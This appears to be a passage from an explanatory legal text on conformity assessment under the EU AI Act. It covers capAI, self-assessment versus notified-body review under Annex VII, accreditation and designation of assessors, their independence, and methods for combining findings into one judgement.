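Floridi, Holweg and colleagues (2022) developed a much fuller procedure, *capAI*, while the Act was still a proposal. The researchers, mainly from Oxford and Bologna, wanted to turn broad ethical principles into criteria that an organisation could verify. *capAI* is probably the best-known method of its kind, and the 91-page paper has been downloaded more than 24,000 times from SSRN, an online library of working papers.

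capAI follows a system through five stages: design, development, evaluation, operation and retirement. CMS's *Complying with future AI regulations in Europe*, a law firm's summary, explains what happens in the first four.

1. **Design.** The organisation plans the system with enough care that staff are not tempted to invent a justification afterwards for however it performs.
2. **Development.** The team first prepares suitable data. It then selects features, trains and tunes the model, and keeps track of versions so that it can explain differences between them.
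3. **Evaluation.** The team tests the system on data it has not seen, covering technical robustness and ethical norms, and then moves it into real use.
4. **Operation.** Staff monitor performance and collect feedback, update the system on a regular cycle, and have a set way of resolving problems.

According to CMS, capAI treats operation as the largest gap in most companies' compliance work. Unlike conventional software, which stays as its developers left it, a machine-learning system bases its outputs on statistical patterns that may shift. Automated pipelines can also retrain the model on new data with little human attention. A new version of the recruitment tool could therefore rank applicants before anyone has repeated the bias tests.

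The procedure produces three documents, which fit the adopted law to different degrees.

| capAI document | Purpose | Fit with the Act as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Internal review protocol | Guides quality assurance and risk management through the system's life | Useful for all three steps of Annex VI, once the provider has matched it to Article 17 and Articles 8 to 15 |
| Summary datasheet | Supplies information for the EU's public database | Registration still exists, but the provider must submit the information that the current Act specifies |
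| External scorecard | Gives customers and others an optional "health check" of good practice | No legal role, and no substitute for instructions for use or the EU declaration of conformity |

The protocol remains the most applicable part of capAI, because its stages resemble the design, development and monitoring that providers must check under Annex VI. The legal definition of AI has since changed from a list of programming techniques in the 2021 proposal to one based on how a system infers its outputs and how autonomously it operates. A company using capAI today should therefore first reclassify its system under the current text. It should also check each planned update against the rules on substantial modification.

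capAI's emphasis on ethics goes beyond the Act in some places, and could distract from it in others. CMS reports that the procedure acknowledges the danger of "ethics shopping", in which a company picks principles that justify what it already does. The essential requirements leave less room for this, since a provider cannot drop human oversight because it prefers to emphasise privacy.

Floridi and colleagues also aimed for an "independent" assessment, which is difficult when a company reviews itself. The four roles CMS lists are the senior manager responsible for AI, the product owner, the project manager and the data scientist. All of them have a stake in the system's success. A provider that uses capAI for internal control would benefit from adding a fifth person with no such stake.

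### The dispute over self-assessment

Legal scholars have objected to providers judging themselves on fundamental rights. They include Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, who analysed the 2021 draft, and Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung, who wrote about the Act in 2024. In recruitment, for example, the provider gains from each sale, while a wrongly rejected applicant bears the loss and has no say in how many such errors are acceptable. Even a careful and honest provider would be deciding how to balance its own interests against other people's rights.

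*Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classifies audits under internal control as first-party auditing because the provider can conduct them itself. It argues for an audit system that includes civil society. Such a system could involve people who know how discrimination occurs in hiring, but they would need access to evidence that the Act mostly reserves for authorities.

The legislature explains in *Recital 125* of the Act, on the European Commission's website, why it considered it appropriate to limit third-party assessment "at least in an initial phase". It accepted that complex, high-risk systems call for an adequate third-party procedure, but noted that professional certifiers' experience was in product safety and that these systems pose different kinds of risk.

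This is a reasonable argument against relying on notified bodies too soon, but a weaker one for relying on providers, since a software company may know no more about discrimination than a lift certifier does. The exception for biometrics also shows that inexperience was not the only consideration. Certifiers are new to that field too, yet providers of biometric systems must use them as long as there are no suitable standards. The legislature seems to have accepted inexperienced assessors where it considered the danger greatest.

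Self-assessment also has a practical advantage. *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (2021), a paper on the draft Act, compares internal control to internal auditing and points out that external auditors often lack access to a company's internal processes.

An employee can read the code history and question the engineers at any time. This access is a smaller advantage over notified bodies, which examine the provider's documentation and procedures, than over researchers who can only test a finished product from outside.

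Supporters of self-assessment can also cite later supervision and the Commission's power to extend notified-body assessment. But supervision may come only after the tool has ranked thousands of people, and the recital sets no end date for the "initial phase", so self-assessment continues until the Commission acts.

### How anyone could tell whether it works

The duty has not yet taken effect, so there is no record of how effective internal control is under the Act. Trials, such as one self-certification of an emotion recognition system, can show whether the steps are workable, but not whether a company with a launch date to meet would record a failure.

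Providers do not routinely submit their assessments to anyone, so the first evidence of how well self-assessment works will probably come from complaints, incident reports and investigations. These will cover a poor sample of systems. Authorities will mostly investigate systems that already look suspicious, which makes self-assessment seem worse than it is. But a tool that ranks older applicants too low may never attract a complaint, because the applicants don't know how it treated anyone else.

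Random checks would give a fairer picture. Suppose authorities drew 60 self-assessed systems at random and repeated each assessment thoroughly. If they found no serious faults, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of all such systems had one. If they found serious faults in six, the true share could plausibly be between roughly 4% and 20%, and they would need a larger sample to narrow that range.

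## Assessment by a notified body

Under Annex VII, a notified body must assess the provider's quality management system and the AI system's technical documentation, and the provider needs a positive decision on both before the system can go on sale. The European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out the steps, which the 2026 amendment left unchanged. Internal control, by contrast, allows a system to go on sale before anyone outside the provider has examined the evidence.

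The company that sells stadiums a system for spotting banned supporters must have it assessed by a notified body as long as there are no standards for the essential requirements.

| Step (point of Annex VII) | What it produces | If the result is negative or leaves doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Application for the quality management system (3.1) | A file on the organisation and the systems it covers | The annex has no rule, but the body will presumably ask for what is missing |
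| Examination of the quality management system (3.2) | A reasoned decision | The provider has to correct its procedures and have them assessed again |
| Application for the AI system (4.1, 4.2) | A file on one system | The annex has no rule, but the body will presumably ask for what is missing |
| Examination of the technical documentation and, where relevant, the data (4.3) | Findings and open questions | The body can ask for more evidence or tests |
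| Further evidence or tests from the provider (4.4) | A fuller file | The body runs its own tests |
| The body's own tests (4.4) | Results that do not depend on the provider | The body can request access to the model if nothing else will settle the matter |
| Access to the model (4.5) | Evidence from inside the system | The body cannot issue a certificate if it still cannot confirm conformity |
| Decision (4.6) | A certificate | The body refuses with detailed reasons, and the provider must retrain the system if the training data fell short |

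### The two applications

The application for the quality management system contains:

- the provider's name and address, and those of its authorised representative if the representative applies
- a list of the AI systems that the quality management system covers
- the technical documentation for each of those systems
- documents on the quality management system, covering every element of Article 17
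- a description of how the provider keeps that system adequate and effective
- a written declaration that the provider has not lodged the same application with another notified body

The application for the AI system needs only the provider's name and address, a similar declaration and the technical documentation. The provider chooses the notified body for this application, and the wording seems to allow a body other than the one that assesses the quality management system. Few companies would gain from using two bodies, since both would have to learn how the same engineers work.

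Supplying the technical documentation for the first application could be a burden. Suppose the stadium company also sells a recruitment tool and runs both products under one quality management system. On a literal reading, it would have to submit the recruitment tool's technical documentation too, although the notified body has no role in assessing that tool. The company could avoid this by setting up a separate quality management system for each product, but would then have to maintain both.

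### Examining the organisation

The notified body determines whether the quality management system satisfies Article 17. If the company follows EN 18286, the body can rely on the presumption of conformity and concentrate on whether staff follow the procedures. For example, if the company's procedures require a new lighting test whenever a stadium moves its cameras, the body could ask for the test reports from the last three moves.

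Annex VII does not describe how the body should carry out this first examination. Point 5 gives the body access to the premises where the provider designs, develops and tests its systems, but that point deals with surveillance after approval. A body that wants to interview engineers on site before deciding would be wise to include that access in its contract.

The notified body must send the provider its conclusions and a reasoned decision. The annex explains in detail what follows a negative decision on the AI system, but not what follows one on the quality management system. In practice, the provider has to correct its procedures and seek approval again, because good test results cannot make up for a quality management system that doesn't meet the requirements of Article 17.

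### Examining the system

The notified body next examines the technical file. Where relevant, the provider must give it full access to the training, validation and testing data it needs for its tasks. The provider can give this access remotely through an API, a software interface that lets the body query the data without taking a copy.

With access to the data, the notified body can make checks that it could not make from a written description. It could find out whether photographs of the same person appear in both the training and test sets, or whether most test images show people in daylight although most matches take place in the evening.

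Suppose the company claims that its system wrongly flags no more than 0.1% of visitors. Its test report covers 500 volunteers who were not in the database, and the system flagged none of them. At 95% confidence, this result shows only that the error rate is below about 0.6%. At a match with 40,000 visitors, an error rate of 0.6% would lead to about 240 false alerts. To support its claim of 0.1%, the company would need to test about 3,000 volunteers with no false alerts.

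Under point 4.4, the body may require the company to supply further evidence or carry out further tests. If the body is not satisfied with the company's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself, "as appropriate". For example, it could test the system on volunteers it recruited itself, whose faces the company could not have used to tune the system.

A notified body must run its own tests only if it is not satisfied with the provider's. If it accepts the provider's reports, it can issue a certificate without ever running the system. How often bodies do their own testing will therefore depend on how demanding they are, and perhaps on who pays for it, which Annex VII does not specify.

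### Access to the model

The body can also get access to the trained model and its relevant parameters, the numerical values the model learned in training. Point 4.5 allows this only if access is necessary to assess conformity, the body has exhausted all other reasonable means and found them insufficient, and it gives reasons for its request. EU law on intellectual property and trade secrets still applies.

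These conditions protect the provider's most valuable asset, but they work better for some faults than for others. If the system often misses people who wear glasses and the body cannot explain why from outside tests, the body has a clear reason to look inside. But if someone has tampered with the training data so that the system ignores anyone wearing a certain pattern, outside tests would reveal this only if a tester happened to try that pattern. Otherwise the body would not know about the fault, so it could hardly show that other methods had failed to explain it.

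The provider may also be unable to grant access if it licenses its face recognition model from a supplier, because it may never have held the parameters. The written agreement that Article 25(4) requires should therefore cover requests from a notified body. Annex VII sets no penalty for withholding the model, but the provider risks being refused a certificate if the body cannot verify that the system complies.

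### The certificate or the refusal

If the system meets the essential requirements, the body issues a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate". It identifies the provider and the system, and gives the conclusions of the examination and any conditions for the certificate's validity. The certificate and its annexes must contain enough information for others to evaluate the system's conformity and, where applicable, to control it in use.

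If the system does not meet the requirements, the notified body must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. The amended Act, in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, requires an appeal procedure against notified bodies' decisions but does not specify how it should work.

If the system fails because of its training data, the provider must retrain it before applying for a new assessment, and the notified body must explain in its refusal what was wrong with the data. For example, if the stadium company's system failed because the company had trained it on too few dark-skinned faces, the company could not just add a warning to the instructions or change the alert threshold.

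The retraining rule covers only training data. If the company trained the system on suitable data but tested it on a poor sample, it has to repeat the tests but not retrain the system. The rule is harder to apply to a system built on someone else's general-purpose model. The annex refers to the data used to train "the AI system", which could mean only the company's own fine-tuning data, or the supplier's much larger data set as well. If the supplier's data counts, the company might have to change its supplier, because it could not retrain the underlying model itself.

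### Independence and competence

Article 31 of the Act sets the requirements for notified bodies, and Osborne Clarke's copy shows that the amendment did not alter them. A notified body must be a legal person established under the law of a member state. It must be independent of:

- the provider whose system it assesses
- the provider's competitors
- any other business with an economic interest in the system

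A notified body, its managers and its assessors may not design, market or advise on high-risk AI systems. The body may still use a high-risk system that it needs for its own operations.

A notified body must always have enough staff with experience with the relevant types of AI, data and computing, and the essential requirements. It may subcontract work, but must know enough to evaluate what the subcontractor has done. It also needs procedures to protect impartiality and confidentiality, suitable cybersecurity, and liability insurance unless the state assumes the liability.

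The confidentiality and cybersecurity rules are especially important for notified bodies because one body may hold documentation from several competitors and have access to their data and models. A leak from that body could expose more trade secrets than a leak from any one of those companies.

### Accreditation standards

A body that wants to become a notified body usually seeks accreditation first, but the 2024 text of Article 29 allows a body without an accreditation certificate to submit documentary evidence instead (European Union, 2024).

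Under the European Union's *Article 30 Notification procedure* (2024), a body may start work as a notified body only if neither the Commission nor another member state objects to its notification. They have two weeks to object if the notification includes an accreditation certificate and two months if it relies on other evidence.

Accreditation bodies check applicants against international standards, and the choice of standard determines which skills they look for. According to Jacobs and colleagues, neither the EU nor any member state has specified which standard applies to Annex VII. The European co-operation for Accreditation, an association of national accreditation bodies, therefore recommends a "preferred standard" for each procedure, but its recommendations are not binding.

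| Standard | Kind of body it covers | Where it is the preferred standard |
|---|---|---|
| EN ISO/IEC 17065 | Bodies that certify products, processes and services | Annex VII and most of the product procedures |
| EN ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Bodies that audit and certify management systems | Several cases in which product law offers module H |
| EN ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | Module A1 for recreational boats, module A2 for pressure equipment and the final inspection of lifts |

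The association prefers ISO/IEC 17065 for Annex VII because the procedure combines an audit of the quality management system with an examination of technical documentation, which counts as product certification.

Module H relies on the manufacturer's quality system, so 17021-1, a standard for management-system auditors, is a natural choice. But meeting 17021-1 alone does not show that a body can assess a technical system. The association therefore also requires auditors to be able to make professional judgements about the product, which the body demonstrates by meeting certain clauses of 17020. Jacobs and colleagues consider this combination adequate. However, an auditor who knows radio equipment well may know little about neural networks, so the accreditation body still needs to check for AI expertise.

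Inspection bodies accredited under 17020, by contrast, are not competent to assess quality management systems. Jacobs and colleagues find this harmless in all three cases. The lift inspection always accompanies module H1, for which 17065 is preferred, and they argue that products eligible for modules A1 or A2 are not high-risk.

That argument is weaker for boats, some of which may be high-risk even under module A1. Since the 2026 amendment, their assessment would have to include the quality management system, which an inspection body accredited only under 17020 is not qualified to assess.

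### Designation after the 2026 amendment

Once a body has gathered its evidence, it applies to the notifying authority of the member state where it is established. European Union legislators changed this stage in three main ways in July 2026.

Bodies that want designation under both the AI Act and a Section A product law can submit a single application and undergo a unified assessment. A body that works under several product laws has to apply only once under the AI Act, and its designation covers all of them. The combined procedure is available only where the product law provides for one, so not every body will be able to use it immediately.

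They also added Annex XIV, a list of 22 codes that define what each body may assess.

| Codes | Number | What they describe | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIP | 11 | The product law that covers the system | AIP 0111, medical devices |
| AIB | 3 | The kind of biometric system | AIB 0203, emotion recognition |
| AIH | 8 | The underlying technology | AIH 0202, machine learning on signals and audio |

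A notified body must be competent in both the system's use and its technology. For software that infers callers' emotions from their voices, a provider would look for a body with codes AIB 0203 and AIH 0202. If the provider later rebuilt the software on a general-purpose model, it would need a body with code AIH 0301, because the machine-learning codes exclude generative and general-purpose AI. It might then have to change its notified body even though the software's use was the same. Agentic AI falls under AIH 0401, a category for emerging technologies that the other codes do not cover.

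The third change concerns bodies that already work under product law and may assess the AI requirements before they are designated under the AI Act. They must first meet the criteria in four paragraphs of Article 31, which cover independence, the ban on outside involvement, professional competence and sufficient expert staff.

It is not clear how long this temporary power lasts. Article 43(3) sets 28 January 2028 as the deadline for applying for designation, but gives no end date for the power. But Recital 18 of the amending regulation describes a power that lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026. On that reading, it would expire about six months before the rules for products apply on 2 August 2028, when manufacturers will need it most. The article is the binding text, so a body that applied on time can probably continue while it waits for a decision. Still, a manufacturer should ask its notified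 body about this before signing a long contract.

### How many bodies are ready

According to the blog post *The orphan line item*, NANDO, the EU's database of notified bodies, listed none for the AI Act in March 2026. This count is only a rough guide, because the post also refers to "very few" full designations, which is hard to reconcile with none, and wrongly includes recruitment systems among those that need a notified body.

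At least two companies had obtained accreditation by then. DEKRA, a German testing company, announced that it had become the first body accredited for biometric AI systems under the Act, through the Dutch Accreditation Council. BSI (2026) announced on 24 March that the same council had granted it temporary accreditation. Both accreditations cover remote identification, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation.

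*Dekra to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems*, in the trade publication Biometric Update, described DEKRA as "officially authorized" to carry out assessments. This overstates DEKRA's status, since a company becomes a notified body only when a member state designates it. In September 2026, BSI still advertised itself as an "accredited" body without mentioning a designation.

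It is unclear from public reports how many bodies have been designated since March. Under the European Commission's *Article 35*, the Commission must publish a list of notified bodies and keep it up to date. A provider should check this list for the body's name and codes, because a body designated for emotion recognition cannot certify a system for remote identification.

The shortage has several causes. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reported that some member states were late in appointing the authorities that designate notified bodies. When the Commission proposed the 2026 amendment, it cited delays in designating assessment bodies, according to a document on the Council of the European Union's website. It also planned guidelines on the competences and designation of these bodies, according to a document on IPEX, an information exchange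 for parliaments in the EU.

Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned that too few organisations would be able to review AI devices, which could "massively hinder" the regulation, as Taylor (2025) reported in *Euro Roundup*. Before the amendment became law, Team-NB estimated in *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules* that designation procedures might begin in early 2027. That would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and assess the devices.

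Team-NB's members have an interest in a lighter procedure and a later deadline, but they also have experience of such a process from the medical device reforms. The temporary power eases the problem for them but does not help providers of biometric systems, who need a body designated under the AI Act eight months earlier, by 2 December 2027. However, demand may build slowly because of the exemption for models already on the market.

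### Duration and cost

Annex VII sets no deadline for any step, so a notified body could take three months or two years without breaching it. No reliable figures exist yet for how long an assessment will take or what it will cost, because providers do not have to undergo one until December 2027 and notified bodies have no track record to base an estimate on.

Medical devices are the nearest comparison. The European Commission found that notified bodies' timelines and quotations varied widely, often without a clear rationale, and responded by setting limits in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977* (2026).

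| Stage | Maximum for medical devices | Limit in Annex VII of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the application and signature of the contract | 30 days | None |
| Audit of the quality management system | 120 days | None |
| Examination of the product | 90 days | None |
| Decision and certificate | 20 days | None |

When a manufacturer uses Annex IX of the Medical Devices Regulation, the notified body must conduct the audit and the product examination in parallel. The maximum duration is then 170 days, compared with 260 if one followed the other.

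The notified body can pause the time limits for its assessment when it needs answers or corrections from the manufacturer, up to four times during the audit and four times during the product examination. The body and the manufacturer agree how long each pause lasts. If a time limit expires, the manufacturer does not receive automatic approval, but the body must continue until it reaches a decision and cannot refuse because the deadline has passed.

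To have a certificate when the rules begin to apply, the stadium company would have to submit a complete application by mid-June 2027 if its assessment took 170 days, or by mid-March if it took 260. Any interruption would mean it had to apply earlier. A company that waits to see whether harmonised standards arrive in time for internal control could therefore apply too late to get its certificate in time.

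The European Commission did not cap medical notified bodies' fees, but it made them more predictable. A quotation must:

- break down the estimated cost between the quality management system and the technical documentation
- include the typical cost of surveillance and unannounced audits
- estimate possible extra costs
- give an expected timeline

The body must warn the manufacturer in advance, with reasons, if costs will exceed the estimate by more than 10%. It must also publish reports on how its actual times and costs compare with its forecasts.

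The maker of the scan-reading software described earlier should benefit from these rules, since its AI assessment is part of the device assessment. The stadium company has no such protection, but could ask for similar terms in its contract. It should not push for speed alone, because a body close to a deadline has a reason to accept the provider's test report instead of recruiting 3,000 volunteers. Published figures on speed and price would not show customers how thorough the body's work had been.

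### Public authorities as assessors

For biometric systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. In most countries, this will probably be the data protection authority. The Act (Osborne Clarke's copy) requires states to appoint either that authority or another that meets equivalent conditions of independence. For EU institutions, the European Data Protection Supervisor acts as the notified body.

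This arrangement keeps sensitive police information away from private companies and removes the commercial tie between assessor and provider. But the same authority approves the system and later supervises it, so if a police face recognition system misidentified people, the authority would have to investigate a product it had certified. It could reduce this problem by giving the two tasks to separate teams.

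Competence may be a greater difficulty. A data protection authority will have lawyers who understand biometric data but may not have engineers who can test a face recognition model. The Act assigns it the role of notified body without the designation procedure that private bodies face.

The Commission appoints the notified body for systems that the AI Office supervises, either because they use the provider's own general-purpose model or because they are part of a very large online platform or search engine. The Commission can withdraw the task immediately if the body performs badly.

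European Union law exempts AI related to regulated products from the AI Office's supervision when the reason for supervision would be that the AI is built on a general-purpose model. Among systems built on such models, the rule will therefore mainly concern biometrics.

The rules for police systems and for the AI Office can overlap. If a company builds a face recognition system on its own general-purpose model and sells it to a police force, Article 43(1) makes the national market surveillance authority the assessor, while Article 75(1e) makes the AI Office responsible. The law enforcement exception in Article 75 covers systems that police authorities themselves provide, not those they buy. The amended Act does not expressly address this case, so the company should ask both authorities before it applies for assessment.

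### Whether paid assessors can be independent

Legal scholars criticize the Act for relying on private bodies that have contracts with the providers they assess. The provider chooses the body, pays its fees and may remain a customer for years, because the body continues to audit the quality management system after approving it. A strict body could lose business to a more lenient one.

The Act includes several safeguards against this. Article 31 bans financial and professional ties between a notified body and the provider. Accreditation bodies and notifying authorities monitor the notified bodies, and a provider may not submit the same application to two notified bodies at once. A provider also cannot easily hide a refusal and try elsewhere, because the European Union's *Article 45 Information obligations of notified bodies* (2024) requires a body to report refusals and withdrawals to its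 notifying authority and to the other notified bodies.

These rules work best against ties that leave a record, such as a shareholding or a consultancy contract, but a body's wish to keep a good customer leaves none. Its influence is also harder to detect than in older fields of product safety, because the Act has so few numerical thresholds. If a body accepts 90% as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, a supervisor may be unable to tell whether the body was lenient or made a reasonable judgement.

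Assessing can also be hard to separate from advising. When BSI announced its accreditation, it promoted a separate service that tests algorithms and data sets. Testing for a fee is not necessarily consultancy, but a body that told a provider how to fix the faults it found and later assessed the result would be judging its own advice. A notifying authority could ask each body to list the other services it has sold to the providers it certifies.

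Authorities could also test notified bodies directly by giving several of them the same technical file with known faults, such as a test set that overlaps with the training data, and comparing what each one finds. This would measure the quality of their work better than refusal rates do, because a low rate might mean only that a body's customers were well prepared.

The procedure for systems under the AI Office partly answers the objection. The provider still pays the notified body directly, but the Commission appoints it, so the provider cannot reward leniency by returning to the same body. The legislature could extend this arrangement to all Annex VII assessments, though this would add to the Commission's work and offer little choice while few bodies hold the right codes. For now, the shortage may give notified bodies some independence, because a body with a waiting list has less reason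 to fear losing a customer.

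## Combining the results into one judgement

After the checks, the assessor must combine the separate findings for each requirement into a single answer. The European Commission's *Article 8* sets the basic rule that a high-risk AI system must comply with the essential requirements. It doesn't rank them or let a strong result on one offset a failure on another. If the recruitment tool keeps perfect logs but its training data are unrepresentative, the tool does not conform.

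The rule covers only requirements that apply to the system. If the Commission limits some of them for a regulated product, the system still has to meet all the requirements that remain.

### Where judgement comes in

Deciding whether a system meets each requirement takes judgement, because Article 8 ties compliance to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The same recruitment tool could therefore comply for one intended purpose but not for another. An identical tool launched in 2031 could also fall short if most such tools make half as many mistakes by then.

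One safeguard can partly make up for the limits of another. According to Article 14 in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, human oversight should deal particularly with risks that persist after the provider has applied the other requirements. The recruitment company may therefore count on recruiters to catch some mistakes when it sets an appropriate accuracy threshold. It must set that threshold before testing, and it needs evidence that recruiters do catch mistakes. If the tool then misses the threshold, the company cannot use the recruiters' oversight again to justify the shortfall.

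Residual risk, the risk that remains after the provider's measures, also calls for judgement. Under Article 9(5), it must be acceptable for each hazard and for the system as a whole, and these two judgements can differ. Suppose the tool has five weaknesses, such as misreading foreign qualifications or penalising career breaks, and each causes it to reject 2% of suitable applicants. The company might reasonably accept any one of them, but if the five are unrelated, the tool rejects almost 10% of suitable applicants. An applicant who trained abroad and later took a career break faces two of these weaknesses.

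The Act does not define "acceptable". A legal article, *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, interprets it through precaution, proportionality and ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). Under ALARP, a company may stop reducing a risk once further improvement would cost far more than it is worth. Article 9(5) looks stricter on design, because it requires the provider to eliminate or reduce risks as far as "technically feasible" and doesn't mention cost. A company that left a known bias in place because retraining was expensive would have a weak defence.

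A system can pass every individual test and still fail the assessment, because its overall residual risk may be unacceptable. The provider judges this first, and a notified body or an authority may disagree. If the risk is unacceptable, the provider may not place the system on the market, as VDE points out.

### Approving the organisation and approving the system

The all-must-pass rule also applies to the two approvals a provider needs under Annex VII, one for its quality management system and one for the AI system. Article 16 likewise lists the two as separate duties.

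Neither approval can replace the other. Suppose the stadium company's current system recognises faces accurately, but nobody in the company has the power to stop a faulty release. The test results apply only to that version, and the company may release a faulty one next month. A company with exemplary procedures may still build a system that fails in poor light.

A single fault can count against both the AI system and the provider's quality management system. For example, if the notified body finds photographs of the same people in the training and test sets, it can no longer trust the test result. It should also ask why the provider's data procedures let the overlap through. A provider using internal control has to make both judgements itself.

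### Five ways of combining findings

Suppose the recruitment company's assessor scores the tool out of 100 on each requirement and sets a pass mark of 80.

| Requirement | Score |
|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | 95 |
| Data (Article 10) | 92 |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | 90 |
| Record-keeping (Article 12) | 94 |
| Transparency (Article 13) | 91 |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | 96 |
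| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | 55 |

The score for Article 15 is low because the tool handles scanned documents poorly. The assessor took 100 applications that the tool had marked suitable and uploaded them again as scans. The tool marked only 55 of the scans suitable. The next table applies five common methods to these results.

| Method | Rule | Result for the tool |
|---|---|---|
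| All must pass | Approve the system only if the finding on every applicable requirement is positive | Fails on Article 15 |
| Lowest score decides | Take the lowest score as the overall score, and approve the system if it is at least 80 | 55, fails |
| Weighted average | Multiply each score by its weight, add the results and divide by the total weight; approve the system if the answer is at least 80 | 87.6 with equal weights, passes |
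| Graded nonconformities | Grade each failure by its seriousness, then apply a fixed rule about which grades block approval | One major nonconformity, fails |
| Structured argument | Accept the main claim only if evidence supports every claim beneath it and no serious objection remains | The claim about Article 15 lacks support, fails |

Only the first method matches Article 8 directly. It also needs no common scale, because the assessor can judge logging by whether the necessary entries exist and accuracy by a percentage. Its weakness is that an assessor who knows one "no" will stop a launch may be tempted to call a borderline result a "yes".

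The lowest-score method gives the same answer here, but only because a score of 55 is bad however it is interpreted. A score of 90 for accuracy may be good enough, while 90 for logging could mean that the tool misses one in ten of the events it has to record. With a pass mark of 80, the lowest-score method would accept both. It also gives a system with one score of 55 the same result as a system with seven such scores.

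The weighted average is the dangerous method because high scores can offset a very low one. The seven scores add up to 613, so their average is 87.6, well above the pass mark of 80. The other six scores are so high that the tool would still pass with a score of 2 for Article 15.

Giving Article 15 more weight doesn't solve the problem. The tool would fail only if Article 15 had more than 34% of the total weight, instead of its equal share of 14%. The other six requirements would then share less than 66%, or under 11% each if divided equally, so the average would be even less sensitive to a failure in human oversight or data. An average can help engineers follow progress between versions, and a voluntary summary such as capAI's scorecard can use one, but an average cannot show whether a system conforms.

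### Graded findings and ordered rules

Auditors of management systems usually grade nonconformities as major or minor. They often grant a certificate while minor ones are still open, as long as the organisation has an acceptable plan for correcting them. A provider cannot treat the essential requirements this way, because even a minor nonconformity with one of them means the system does not meet it. The provider could leave a nonconformity open if staff had broken an internal rule that goes beyond the Act, such as a rule to use the company's report template.

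Grades are useful only if assessors apply them consistently. *CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) presents a method intended to achieve this in ISO/IEC 42001 audits of organisations whose AI controls physical machines such as robots. The method splits the standard into 159 questions. For each question, an assessor records the evidence, how far the organisation meets the requirement, and how serious a failure would be. Software then goes through 26 rules in a fixed order, and the first rule that matches decides the finding.

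The recruitment tool falls outside the intended field of CEDAR-42001, but an invented list of five rules shows how the approach would work:

1. If the evidence does not settle whether the tool meets the requirement, record "not assessed".
2. If the tool does not meet it and the failure could cost applicants a job, record a major nonconformity.
3. If the tool does not meet it, record a minor nonconformity.
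4. If the tool meets it but the evidence points to a specific improvement, record an opportunity for improvement.
5. Otherwise, record conformity.

The failure on scanned applications matches both rule 2 and rule 3. Because rule 2 comes first, the finding is a major nonconformity. If the company swapped the two rules, every failure would become minor, so an assessor has to check the order of the rules as well as their wording. To comply with Article 8, the company would also need a final rule that it will approve the tool only if the finding for every essential requirement is conformity or an opportunity for improvement.

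Surve and colleagues tested their method on a fictional maker of mobile robots, for which they wrote a full set of company records. The 159 questions produced 143 findings of conformity, one opportunity for improvement, eight minor nonconformities and seven major ones. A summary that gave only the 89.9% conformity rate would have left out the seven major nonconformities.

They also looked for practices that conformed but were weak. They scored each practice from 0 to 4 on five qualities, and defined "high assurance" as an average of at least 2.5 for monitoring, improvement and coordination across the parts of the system. Only 49 of the 143 conforming answers (34.3%) reached that level. With the same evidence, other thresholds and ways of averaging gave shares from 22.4% to 46.2%, so the choice of formula alone could double the share of practices that looked strong.

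The test shows that the method runs from start to finish, but not that it gives the right answers. The company was invented, and its records triggered only nine of the 26 rules. The software always gives the same finding for the same inputs, but people choose those inputs, and the researchers have not shown that two assessors would choose the same ones.

*From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* (Forster, Autischer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler grading for job-matching software. "Hard" findings, such as a materially wrong entry in a candidate's profile, stop the process until someone corrects the error. "Soft" findings, such as recurring differences in how the software extracts skills from different groups, do not stop the process, but the system records them and uses them when setting later fairness limits.

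The proposal is untested, but keeping soft findings makes sense for conformity assessment too. A small difference between men and women in one version of the recruitment tool might be due to chance. If the same difference appears in four consecutive versions, the company should investigate.

### Arguments that link claims to evidence

Engineers in safety-critical fields often write an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. The assessor breaks the main claim into smaller ones until test results or documents can support each of them. The argument also has to state why the evidence supports the claim, and what might undermine it. Part of the argument for the recruitment tool might look like this:

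| Part of the argument | Content |
|---|---|
| Main claim | The tool meets Article 15 for its intended purpose |
| Supporting claim | It marks at least 90% of applications correctly |
| Evidence | It marked 920 of 1,000 test applications correctly |
| Assumption | The test applications resemble those that customers receive |
| Objection | All 1,000 were digital files, but customers also upload scans |

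The accuracy test was sound, and its result alone gives no reason to doubt it. The problem is the assumption, which a list of scores does not show. The company can also see from the argument that its next step is either to make the tool work on scans or to exclude them from the intended purpose.

The main danger is that people write these arguments to reach a positive answer. A long, well-organised argument can look convincing even if most of it depends on one weak assumption. To counter this, the company could ask someone to list every objection they can find, and approve the tool only once the assessor has answered each with evidence.

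### The Fraunhofer catalogue

Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023), in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, turned this kind of argument into a full procedure. It is better known as the Fraunhofer AI Assessment Catalogue, after the German research organisation where most of them work. The catalogue covers six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. The assessor first works down from risks to criteria, and then back up from evidence to a judgement:

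1. **Relevance.** The assessor rates the damage that a failure in each dimension could cause as low, medium or high, and skips any dimension with a low rating. Reliability never gets a low rating, because if a system's mistakes did not matter, random output would do just as well.
2. **Risks and criteria.** Each remaining dimension has several risk areas. Reliability has five, including robustness and the handling of uncertainty. For each area, the assessor identifies the risks and sets criteria for keeping them acceptable.
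3. **Measures.** The developer documents tests and safeguards for the data, the AI component, the surrounding system and later operation.
4. **Risk area.** The assessor compares this evidence with the criteria and records every shortfall. A shortfall does not automatically mean failure.
5. **Dimension.** The assessor considers the shortfalls together and classes the remaining risk as negligible, non-negligible but acceptable, or unacceptable.
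6. **Overall judgement.** The assessor compares the dimensions, including any conflicts between them.

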